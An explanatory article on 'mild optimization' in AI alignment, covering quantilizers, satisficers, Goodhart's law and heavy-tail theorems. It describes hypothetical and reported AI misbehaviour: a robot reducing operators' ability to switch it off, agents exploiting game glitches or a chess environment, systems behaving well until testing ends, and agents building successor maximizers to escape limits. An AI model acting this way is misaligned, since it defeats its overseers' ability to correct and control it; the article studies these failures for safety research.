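# Mild optimization: the open problem of building AI agents that do not push their goals to extremes

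## What mild optimization means and how it became a research problem

Mild optimization is the problem of designing an AI agent that pursues a goal until it has done well enough and then stops, without using more resources and cleverness to raise its score slightly further. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. In the standard example, someone asks a very capable agent to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a less mild one might carry on until it has filled galaxies with pink cars, because it is still working on what Eliezer Yudkowsky called "the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score" in *Mild optimization*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit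 behind most of the early work on the problem.

An agent whose goal is one pink car can keep trying to raise the probability that the car is pink. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives a plainer example, an agent told to make only 1,000 paperclips. It makes them, then uses every resource and trick at its disposal to be sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults.

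The agent behaves this way because it can never be quite certain. Suppose its score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so extra pink cars add nothing. A plan with a 0.9999 probability of success still ranks above one with a 0.999 probability. Checking the paint again raises the probability slightly, and so does painting a spare car in case the first doesn't count. Yudkowsky gave a sufficient condition for the agent to use up all the energy there is: for every prospect, there is a better one that uses one more erg (a tiny unit of energy). That condition is strong, and an agent whose score also counted the energy it used might not meet it, but a score that depends only on whether a car is pink gives the agent no reason to stop.

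An example from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, shows why the last fraction of a percent might matter to other people. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a talk she gave in 2016, a robot has the goal of putting a sandwich in a room. If it walks over and makes one, it has a 99.9% chance of success. There is always some chance that a person will switch the robot off, and a policy that makes this less likely might raise its chance of success to 99.9999%. The robot could therefore gain part of the missing 0.1% by reducing its operators' ability to interfere.

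### Basic terms

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might meet. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a policy's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability under that policy. If a sandwich in the room counts as 1 and no sandwich counts as 0, a policy's expected utility is the probability of getting a sandwich. Taylor's two policies have expected utilities of 0.999 and 0.999999.

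A maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, even if the next-best option is only 0.000999 lower. It ignores effects on bystanders unless its utility function counts them.

A proxy objective is the goal a system is given, which matches what its designers want only imperfectly. Taylor and colleagues used the example of a system that learns to play video games for points. Points are a reasonable measure of playing well until the system finds a glitch that yields enormous scores. It then exploits the glitch and ignores the parts of the game that interested the programmers. If designers could write down exactly what they want, including everything they want to preserve, there would be much less need for mild optimization.

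Several proposals for mild agents start from a model of ordinary behavior called a base distribution. This is a reference probability distribution over actions that designers consider reasonably safe, and a mild agent departs from it only to a limited extent. For the car, it might describe what human painters do when a customer asks for a pink car. They usually spray it, sometimes use a brush, occasionally botch the job, and almost never do anything extreme.

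Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, puts a number on "only so far". For a base distribution $Q$ and a new distribution $P$ over the same options, it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

which gives an answer in bits (with natural logarithms the answer comes in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats). Take a fair coin as the base and bend it so that it lands heads 90% of the time. The cost is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.763 − 0.232, which is about 0.53 bits. A coin that always lands heads costs exactly 1 bit, and a coin left alone costs nothing. The measure is not symmetric: starting from the bent coin and straightening it costs about 0.74 bits. And if $P$ gives any probability to something that $Q$ rules out entirely, the divergence is infinite.

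### From Bostrom's paperclips to the 2014 agenda

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry about agents that won't stop to a wide audience. Bostrom described a failure he called infrastructure profusion, in which an agent turns most of the available resources into equipment for its goal, at humanity's expense. He argued that giving the agent a fixed target, such as a million paperclips, would not make it stop there, because a reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed to achieve its goal". Counting and recounting the paperclips therefore always has a higher expected utility than halting.

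Bostrom allowed for exceptions. The agent might stop if it had a special kind of motivation system, or if its final goal penalized strategies with excessively wide-ranging impacts. The penalty idea developed into the study of impact measures, which quantify how much an agent changes the world. Mild optimization roughly corresponds to the "special kind" of motivation system, though Bostrom's phrase gives almost no guidance on what to build.

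An online reading group worked through the book that winter, and its post on this chapter, *Superintelligence 12*, describes the problem without naming it. One of its suggested research projects asks whether there is some way to request ten paperclips without also requesting that the whole universe be used to slightly improve the odds of success. The post also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought that such scenarios project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when being smart is not the same as wanting something. Pinker is right about that difference, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a drive to dominate. It requires only an agent that always takes the option with the higher expected score and is never quite certain it has succeeded.

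One participant in the discussion had a better objection. Citing the economist Herbert Simon, he wrote that people do not optimize but satisfice, meaning that they accept an answer that is good enough, and that a sensibly designed machine would do the same. Another replied that human minds are messy products of natural selection, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function. They did not reach agreement, and it is unclear how many real systems will ever resemble the maximizer in the examples. But building a machine that satisfices would still require turning "good enough" into a rule that the machine can follow.

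Bostrom had suggested the simplest such rule, satisficing, but as Taylor and colleagues later noted, he had also acknowledged its flaw. If a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% probability of success, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible, and that plan passes the threshold. Satisficing works if the system considers the easy plans first, but nothing guarantees that it will. Stuart Armstrong had published a forum post titled "Satisficers want to become maximisers" as early as October 2011, so doubts about satisficing are older than the name of the problem.

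MIRI's technical research agenda, announced in December 2014, does not include mild optimization. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) organized the agenda around three challenges: building agents that reliably pursue any given goal, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making designs that tolerate the programmers' mistakes. (The paper was called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" until MIRI renamed it in 2016.) Most of the paper covers the first challenge, with topics such as decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty.

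The closest relative of mild optimization is part of the third challenge. Soares and Fallenstein called it domesticity and asked how to give an intelligent agent a safe incentive to have a low impact. They thought this was harder than it looks. An order not to affect the physical world makes no sense, because the agent's memory chips are physical objects, and an agent allowed to use only its own hardware might still turn its motherboard into a makeshift radio. These problems concern how much the agent changes the world, and the 2014 agenda did not cover the separate question of how hard it tries.

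### Taylor's quantilizers and the 2016 agenda

Taylor made the first formal proposal, posting a result about agents called quantilizers on a research forum in September 2015. MIRI announced the full paper, "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization", that November, ahead of a workshop on AI, ethics and society. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution, so it favors good results without seeking the most extreme one. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), motivates this with the example of an expected utility maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market and which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's title uses the phrase "limited optimization", but the working name changed within a year.

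Mild optimization got its own heading in July 2016, when Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. MIRI said it would spend about half of its research time on this agenda from then on. The 2014 program did not depend on how advanced AI would arrive, while the new one was meant for the case in which it arrives fairly soon and descends from existing machine learning. In her talk, Taylor listed three assumptions behind the agenda. General AI might come within a couple of decades, it would descend from existing machine learning, and it would be a good idea to build systems for concrete tasks such as "cure cancer" or "build a million houses". She was not confident that all three were true, but she thought they were plausible enough to deserve attention.

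The agenda has eight topics. Three are ways of keeping people involved: detecting ambiguous cases and asking about them, imitating humans, and helping an overseer judge what a system has done. The other five are for systems that act with more autonomy: goals defined in terms of the world rather than the system's own sensors, concepts that exclude highly atypical cases, impact measures, mild optimization, and ways to remove the default incentives to deceive operators or compete for resources.

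MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the announcement, includes a chart that matches these topics with those of the 2014 agenda and of the separate "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" program, which Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain had led. The chart matches impact measures with domesticity, but mild optimization has no counterpart in either program. MIRI also explained that mild optimization limits the resources a system puts into its decision, while impact measures limit how much change it decides to cause.

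The agenda describes mild optimization in openly informal terms. A mild system should pursue its goals "without trying too hard" and stop once it has achieved them pretty well. It should do enough to succeed with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough but not "maximally clever". Taylor and colleagues then asked how to build systems, and write goals for them, so that they "don't optimize more than they have to". They did not define this phrase, and finding a definition is a large part of the problem. Quick definitions can easily go wrong. In a talk for a general audience, Taylor described a system that is satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and stops looking for better policies once it has found one that meets the threshold. Read literally, this is satisficing, which has the problem shown by the example of the 1,234,567 paperclips.

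Taylor and colleagues granted that many systems of their day were already mild optimizers, but attributed this to a lack of resources and capabilities. A program that cannot find the glitch in a game will not exploit it, but a more capable successor might. They argued that smarter systems can be less likely to win in the sense people care about, because they are better at finding loopholes. Their general standard for solutions was that a method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only while the system is ignorant of some discoverable fact or unable to come up with some strategy.

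Engineers did have a few deliberate ways to hold a system back. Chess program developers limited how many moves ahead their programs searched, because people don't enjoy playing an opponent that always wins. In machine learning, early stopping means ending training before a model fits its training data too closely, and Taylor and colleagues counted it as ad hoc mild optimization. These methods work, but mainly by making the system do less than it could.

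The agenda calls mild optimization "a wide-open field of study". Regularization, the standard technique of adding a penalty that steers a learner away from extreme solutions, looked relevant, but nobody knew how to penalize "optimizing too hard" because nobody knew how to measure optimization. Taylor and colleagues knew of no one who had tried. Of the two direct proposals, satisficing had the flaw that Bostrom admitted. Quantilizing needed a base distribution in which a random action from the top 1% would probably complete the task and an ordinary random action would be safe, and they called such a distribution difficult to define.

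So the suggestions for further work are first steps. One is a penalty on displayed intelligence that would make a system work quickly and use few resources, rather than just make it less intelligent. Another is a set of Atari-like games with deliberately planted bugs, which researchers could use to look for methods that score well without exploiting the bugs. Taylor and colleagues also wanted to extend quantilizers to cases where the base distribution is hard to specify. They hoped that progress on the eighth topic would help too, because if a system had no incentive to modify itself or acquire more computing power, its designers might be able to tune it to perform well enough and trust it to stay at that level.

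### Yudkowsky's Arbital page and its date

Yudkowsky's Arbital article is the other founding text. It collects rival names for the idea, including "soft optimization", "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation". Forum posts from 2023 still use "soft optimization". The article also gives the clearest reason for wanting mildness, which is that powerful optimization stresses every flaw in a system, so an agent that optimizes less hard is less likely to break whichever part its designers got wrong. Yudkowsky meant mildness as a fallback. He thought designers should still make every other part as sound as they can, and should not plan on needing the protection.

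The Arbital article's original date is uncertain because the surviving copies, on Arbital's mirror and elsewhere, do not give one. The "last edit" of 19 February 2025 on LessWrong's copy, *Mild optimization*, records a change to that copy. The article discusses Taylor's quantilizer, and that passage is unlikely to be older than her forum post of September 2015. The page existed by 28 December 2020, when a LessWrong editor added a link to it. A reasonable guess is 2016, because the Alignment Forum dates a sister article, on what Yudkowsky called optimization daemons, to "probably in 2016", and the mild optimization page uses the same vocabulary. This evidence is too weak to show whether the page came before or after the July 2016 agenda.

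The two texts differ on how useful experiments would be, although Yudkowsky had a hand in both. The agenda proposes buggy games as experiments that someone could run on existing algorithms. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky doubted that experiments would address what he saw as the hardest part, an agent that stays mild itself but builds a second AI to do the hard optimizing, or lets such a process arise inside its own computations. Machine learning systems of the time hardly showed either behavior, and he did not think a toy problem could represent them faithfully. He expected most of the progress to come from "unbounded analysis", reasoning about idealized agents with unlimited computing power. The games could show whether a method leaves a planted bug alone, but a game in which the player cannot build a second player could not show much about the failure that worried him most.

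## Why pushing an imperfect objective to its maximum goes wrong

Mild optimizers are needed because a higher score on a proxy objective doesn't always mean a better result for the people who chose it. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

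The slogan covers both cases where a measure becomes a little less informative and cases where chasing it ruins the thing it was meant to measure. Someone deciding how hard an agent should optimize needs to know which outcome to expect, and how soon.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four kinds. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a measure of it, and who permits only states of the world in which the measure passes a threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimization pressure.

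Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the measure equals the goal plus a random error, selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems from MIRI, gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to play better, but a coach who expects the trend to hold as strongly for the tallest recruits will be disappointed.

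Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes the world into a region where nobody has observed how the measure relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. The link between measured wind speed and damage on ordinary days will then fail in a severe storm.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model (a network that predicts human judgments) may learn to favor length, and optimizing for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

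Adversarial Goodhart needs another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which they treat as doubtful history, in which British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that even a lone AI system can face this problem, because a rich enough space of options will contain some that carry out adversarial strategies of their own, and a powerful search can find them.

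They also claim that the four tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization gets stronger. This is a rough generalization without a model behind it, and the umbrella mistake doesn't require strong optimization. The claim is more convincing for the last two, because an extremal failure may give no sign under weak optimization and an adversary has a reason to behave until testing is over. So a proxy that passes every test under weak optimization may still fail in either way later.

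### The optimizer's curse in numbers

Suppose an agent must choose among 100 equally good options, and its estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option that looks best will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. This rises to about 3.9 with 10,000 options and 4.9 with a million. Searching more options makes the agent expect a better result, even though the result stays the same. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

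Searching longer can still lead to a better choice, even though the winning score overstates the true value by more. Suppose the options' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 100 options then scores about 3.5 and is really worth about 1.8, while the best-looking of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. Regressional Goodhart by itself is therefore a reason to discount the score, but only a weak reason to stop early.

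Here the discount halves every score. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as using a Bayes estimate, which combines the measurement with prior knowledge of what values are typical. Sometimes this correction also leads to a better choice. In their example the true values vary with a standard deviation of 1, but each measurement is wrong by exactly 10, upward or downward with equal probability. An agent that trusts the raw scores chooses only among options with an upward error, so from 100 options it gets the best of about 50, worth about 2.2. An agent that corrects for the error gets nearly the best of all 100, worth about 2.5.

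Bayes estimates often take too much computation, and they are only as good as the prior. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any prior could be trusted to assess proposals that a powerful search had optimized to look good to it. They add that human judgment certainly couldn't be, so the problem would remain even for an AI whose judgments about values matched a person's perfectly.

### What the proxy leaves out

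Extremal failures are worse because the loss can exceed anything the noise would cause. They should also be common, according to an argument long associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An objective usually depends on only some of the things people care about, and an optimizer has no reason to protect the rest. If changing one of the omitted variables helps achieve the objective, the optimizer will often push that variable to an extreme.

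Suppose an assistant plans someone's week of 100 waking hours and scores each plan by the work that gets done. The score is the square root of the hours worked, and the week's value is that score plus the square root of the hours left for the rest of the person's life. Up to 50 hours, more work makes the week better, so anyone who had seen only ordinary weeks would think work is an excellent proxy. At 99 hours the score is 9.95 and the week is worth 10.95. Working the last hour raises the score by half a percent, to 10, but lowers the week's value by almost 9%, also to 10. An assistant that stopped at 95% of the maximum score would leave nearly ten hours free, and the week would be worth 12.6.

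Maier, Maier and David (2025) state in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that when a proxy omits features that matter, optimization trades arbitrarily large damage to those features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy.

The damage can also come from a single rare option. Suppose the video game with the glitch has three ways of playing it, with invented numbers for each. The glitch gives the most points but has negative value to the designers. Without optimization, the system uses the glitch once in 10,000 games. Optimization multiplies the share of each option by $e^{\beta \times \text{points}}$ and rescales the shares to add up to 100%, so a larger β means more optimization pressure.

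| Way of playing | Points | Worth to designers | Share at β = 0 | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 1 | 1 | 90% | 54.4% | 10.5% |
| Skilled play | 3 | 3 | 9.99% | 44.7% | 63.7% |
| Glitch | 6 | −10 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 25.7% |

Average points rise from 1.20 to 1.94 and then to 3.56, while the average worth to the designers rises from 1.20 to 1.79 and then falls to −0.56. A maximizer would use the glitch every time. A designer who tested only β = 0 and β = 1 would see both averages improve and would probably recommend raising β further.

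The reweighting rule has a practical counterpart in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's ratings. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), an economics paper, treats this training as an exponential reweighting of a model's outputs. One of its propositions is that the procedure can amplify the error when the learned reward differs from true quality.

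### Light tails and heavy tails

Whether more optimization pressure helps or hurts depends heavily on how often the proxy is badly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) made this precise in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. They then consider keeping only the top fraction by $M$ from a population of candidates, such as research papers, strategic plans or neural networks, and study whether the average $G$ of those kept continues to rise as the fraction shrinks.

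The answer depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail, so a value ten standard deviations from the mean practically never occurs. A power law has a heavy tail because each doubling in size only divides the frequency by a fixed factor, as is roughly true of large fortunes.

To pass the same threshold, a worthless candidate with a goal value of 0 needs an error 1 larger than an excellent candidate with a value of 1 does. When errors are normal, that extra unit becomes less likely as the threshold rises, so the excellent candidate's advantage keeps growing. When errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, the advantage stays fixed, and the excellent candidate is about 22,000 times as likely to pass whether the threshold is 2 or 200. When errors follow a power law, the advantage shrinks toward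 zero. If the probability of an error exceeding $x$ falls as $x^{-2.5}$, the excellent candidate is 5.7 times as likely to pass a threshold of 2, 1.3 times as likely to pass 10, and only 0.25% more likely to pass 1,000.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems follow this pattern. With a normal goal and normal errors, the average goal keeps rising. The correlation between measure and goal among the selected candidates falls to zero, but extremely slowly. By their approximation, if the errors are a tenth as variable as the goal, the correlation stays clearly positive until selection keeps only about one candidate in 5 × 10²¹. With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential errors, the average goal climbs to a plateau (about 0.90 when the mean error is 0.1), so further selection neither helps nor hurts. With the same goal and power-law errors, the average goal climbs, then drops sharply, and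 ends where it would have been with no selection.

When the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the measure becomes an almost perfect guide to the goal at its highest values. If the discrepancy's tail is heavier, selecting on the measure eventually becomes harmful, though in one example this started only when selecting about the top one in four million.

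A rule of thumb drawn from the heavy-tailed cases is that selecting more strictly than the top 14% may be counterproductive, even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995.

When the error is independent of the goal, a better candidate always needs less luck to pass, so the candidates that pass are on average at least as good as the whole population. Heavy-tailed error can erase everything gained by optimizing, but it cannot make the average result worse than not optimizing unless the error depends on the goal.

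El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed such a case, in which the worst candidates have the heaviest error tails. As selection tightens, the average goal value of the selected candidates falls without limit. Checking the proxy's bias and spread at every level of the goal would not reveal the problem, because the errors average zero and have the same variance at each level.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation system whose user grows attached to content it has already shown. The measure used to choose the algorithm underestimated this effect, but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the best reached a true score of 56,539, while the one that scored highest on the measure reached only 986. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, and the model is very simple. But the failure came from an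 ordinary modeling mistake, not from a distribution chosen to produce it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. For normally distributed goal and discrepancy they found that, as the threshold $m$ rises,

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

where $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the discrepancy and $c$ their covariance. They assume that $a$ is larger than $b$, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. More generally, it is positive whenever proxy and goal are positively correlated at the start. In this light-tailed world, a proxy that begins as a useful guide never turns harmful, however hard anyone pushes it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect benign, because the correlation at the top vanishes while the goal keeps growing.

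In their heavy-tailed example, by contrast, large discrepancies occur mostly where the goal is small, so pushing up the measure drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the average goal by 4 if the discrepancy's density falls as $x^{-3}$, and by 16 if it falls as $x^{-5}$. So heavier tails are not always worse, and how the errors relate to the goal matters as much as their size.

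The word "strong" also changed meaning between the two papers. In the 2024 paper, it covered any case where the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates, including cases where the average returns to its starting level. In the 2025 paper, it means that the goal falls to its minimum.

### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

Maier and colleagues use these results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems. A trained network never fully satisfies its objective, because the network has limited capacity, the data are a finite sample and the optimization stops short of the best solution. The objective is also an imperfect translation of what the developers want, so a discrepancy is inevitable. Avoiding the strong regime would require the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal, and nobody can check this because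 nobody can write the goal down mathematically. Developers cannot locate the breaking point beforehand, and passing it could be irreversible with capable agents that might resist correction.

The point where further optimization starts to do harm is hard to locate, because ordinary samples contain few cases from the tail of a distribution and extremal failures, by definition, don't show up in ordinary cases. But people can judge individual results even when they can't write the goal as a formula, and tails leave some trace in data. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) adapted an optimization method to measure the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They proved that in that case, loosening the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point lets the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true utility. With heavy-tailed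 error, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues warn that heavy tails are common in real applications and that future rewards could have them, so their measurement offers little reassurance beyond the models they tested.

The claim that the strong regime is a plausible default has weaker support. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover particular families of distributions. They use "strong" in roughly the 2024 sense, and under independence that can mean no more than losing the gains from optimization. Outcomes worse than that require errors concentrated on bad options. Such errors might well be common, because a system can fail along any of the many dimensions its objective omits. Maier and colleagues also cite reasoning models that exploited flaws in a chess environment when the models judged their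 opponent too strong to beat legally. But examples of exploits don't establish how errors are distributed across everything a system might do.

Even if the whole argument is right, it supports having a limit but doesn't show where to put it. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. But a margin has to be measured from the point where further optimization starts to do harm, and they argue that nobody knows where that point is. A limit set too high gives no protection, and in the light-tailed cases any limit gives up real value. Restricting capacity also fails the long-term standard of Taylor and colleagues, because it works only by keeping the system less capable.

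A less ambitious alternative is to raise the optimization pressure gradually and check the results against something other than the proxy. This would work in the video game above, where anyone watching the play would notice the glitch. It wouldn't work if the system behaves well until the checks are over, or if the first visible failure is too large to undo. The argument for a fixed limit is strongest in those two cases.

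### The claim that extreme optimization ends in extinction

The strongest claim about over-optimizing a proxy is that almost any goal, pursued far enough, would kill everyone. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) named this hypothesis Extinction-level Goodhart's Law in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They asked what kind of model could test it, without taking a position on whether it is true.

They give a representative argument for the hypothesis. Any specification of human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has an incentive to disrupt its environment, since it can dismantle almost anything for resources. People depend on that environment, so extreme disruption would drive them extinct. Restrictions on the agent's actions would fail, because a powerful enough agent could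 work through other people, build tools or copies of itself, dismantle the restrictions, or do something nobody foresaw.

Each step of the argument can be evaluated only in a model that meets a particular condition. The model can't have built-in actions labeled "help" and "harm", because part of the argument is that such things are hard to define. Nearly everything in the model must be modifiable, and one possible outcome must represent human extinction. The model needs at least one of the ways around restrictions, such as other agents that react flexibly. A boat-racing game in which the captain can crash does not qualify. A rigorous proof also requires a model simple enough for experts to find near-optimal strategies and show that they are near-optimal. Some variants of poker are simple enough, but the real world and detailed simulations of it are not.

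The last requirement is simplicity, but all the others add complexity. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the dynamics behind the risk, whether or not the risk is real. The tail theorems don't solve this problem, because in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model the goal is a number attached to each candidate, and there is no environment for an agent to take apart. Their results can show that a proxy fails, and even that it fails without limit, but not what the failure would consist of.

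Kovarik and colleagues examined the hypothesis only in the limit of extreme optimization. They distinguish this version from a quantitative one, which would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause undesirable outcomes and how that amount depends on the goal. They did not attempt the quantitative version, but the designers of a mild optimizer would need it, because a mild optimizer is meant to stop well short of the limit.

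## What a satisfactory mild optimizer would have to do

The writings of Taylor, Yudkowsky and their colleagues contain about seven conditions for a mild agent's decision rule, though the group never published them as a single list. They stated some of the conditions outright, and others appear only as objections to particular designs.

1. The agent completes the task. An agent that does nothing is perfectly mild and useless.
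2. The rule excludes extreme solutions. If it only leaves room for mild ones, the agent may still choose the plan that fills galaxies with pink cars.
3. The rule has a mildness parameter, an adjustable setting for how hard the agent optimizes. Curing a disease takes more optimization than painting a car, so any fixed level would be too weak for one job or needlessly strong for the other.
4. An agent with limited computation can follow the rule. Nobody can build a machine that compares every possible plan.
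5. The rule is reflectively stable, meaning that the agent does not choose to replace its way of deciding, or to build successors that decide differently. Without this, the agent may be mild only until it first rewrites its own code.
6. Optimization by successors, tools or processes inside the agent counts against the agent. Otherwise it could stay mild on paper while something else did the dangerous part.
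7. Safety does not rest on the agent's ignorance of a loophole, as the 2016 agenda already required.

Taylor and colleagues had in mind a high standard for meeting these conditions, with guarantees as strong as zero significant mistakes after a certain period. They also rejected methods that work in theory but need too many resources to be practical.

### Permitting and excluding

If we treat a decision rule as the set of policies it allows, we can state exactly how permitting mild plans differs from excluding extreme ones. Suppose a robot has to paint a car pink and can choose among five policies, whose chances of success are invented for this example.

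| Policy | Chance of at least one pink car |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Paint the car with a brush | 0.96 |
| Spray the car and check the result | 0.98 |
| Spray the car, paint a thousand spares and lock the owner out | 0.9999 |
| Build a maximizer whose goal is a pink car | 0.99999999 |

A maximizer's rule allows only the last policy. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 may choose any policy except doing nothing. A rule permits mildness if it allows at least one mild policy, and it excludes extremes if it allows no extreme ones. The 0.95 threshold permits mildness but does not exclude extremes, so what happens to the owner depends on how the robot picks among the four policies the threshold allows.

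For any threshold $\theta$, the satisficer's set is

$$A_\theta = \{\pi : EU(\pi) \ge \theta\}$$

where $EU(\pi)$ is the expected utility of policy $\pi$. If a policy is in this set, so is every policy with a higher expected utility. Unless the set is empty, it therefore includes whatever a maximizer would do. Lowering $\theta$ from 0.95 to 0.5 adds policies and removes none, so the threshold looks like a mildness parameter but doesn't work as one.

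An upper limit doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the robot may accept only policies with an expected utility between 0.95 and 0.97. The rule now excludes building the maximizer, because its expected utility is above 0.97. But the robot could toss a weighted coin, build the maximizer with probability 0.96 and otherwise do nothing. This policy has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.96, so the rule allows it. The same method works for any target below the maximum, so no rule based on expected utility alone can exclude extreme policies.

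The simplest agents in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* aim to make the expected value of some variable equal to a given target. This improves on maximizing because the agent no longer has a reason to prefer 0.9999 to 0.999. But many policies can hit the target, so the designers still need another way to choose among them, such as how unusual a policy is, how much computation it takes or how much it changes the world.

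A rule that picks at random, as a quantilizer does, must meet a softer requirement, which is to keep the probability of an extreme policy low enough. Both versions of the requirement depend on knowing which policies are extreme. It is obvious which ones are extreme in the table above, but no one has a general definition. If designers could list every extreme policy, they could forbid them all.

### Capped utilities and thresholds

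A capped utility function gives no credit for pink cars after the first, but it still ranks a 0.9999 chance of success above a 0.999 chance. It therefore allows only the most reliable policy in the table, which is to build the maximizer. This is worse than the threshold, which also allows the brush.

Capping does protect against one mistake, which is accepting a plan because it has a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. In the discussion under Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a commenter compared two agents that should settle for nine paperclips. One accepts any plan whose expected number of paperclips is at least nine. It would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. The other caps the value of each outcome at nine before averaging. It values the gamble at almost nothing, so it would rather make nine paperclips.

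Yudkowsky pointed out in Arbital's *Other-izing* that thresholds also have the opposite problem, because they let an agent throw away value for no reason. If some policy has an expected utility of 0.98 and the threshold is 0.95, the agent may mix that policy with up to a 3% chance of one worth 0. In the pink-car example, a policy is worth 0 whenever no car is pink, whether the agent leaves the car alone or burns down the garage. Yudkowsky thought people would be fairly disturbed to see an otherwise aligned AI behave like this.

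A threshold suits an agent with limited computation, since the agent can accept the first adequate plan and stop searching. But the agent's safety then depends on it considering easy plans first, a flaw that Bostrom acknowledged. Someone could test for this flaw by giving the agent a complete list of plans, including extreme ones, in random order.

### Conservative concepts

Another way to exclude extremes is to narrow what counts as success. Taylor and colleagues' agenda covers this under its own heading, conservative concepts, alongside mild optimization. Their example is a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make one. The designers want a fairly average screwdriver, but an extremely tiny one might be cheaper and easier to produce and still fit the concept the system has learned.

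The simplest concept that separates the two piles of examples is too wide. It only has to classify the objects in the piles correctly, so it may include odd things that nobody thought to put there. The narrowest concept contains only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set. The system can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it might report that it can't make any new screwdrivers. A useful concept has to lie somewhere between these two.

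Taylor and colleagues found problems with each of the obvious methods. One could train a classifier and ask for the object it most confidently classifies as a screwdriver, but this searches directly for the classifier's mistakes. Adding strange objects to the training data helps only if people can label them correctly, and even then many models keep other weaknesses of the same kind. Inferring a reward function from people's behavior has a similar problem, because the system would by default learn a simple boundary and then choose options at its edges.

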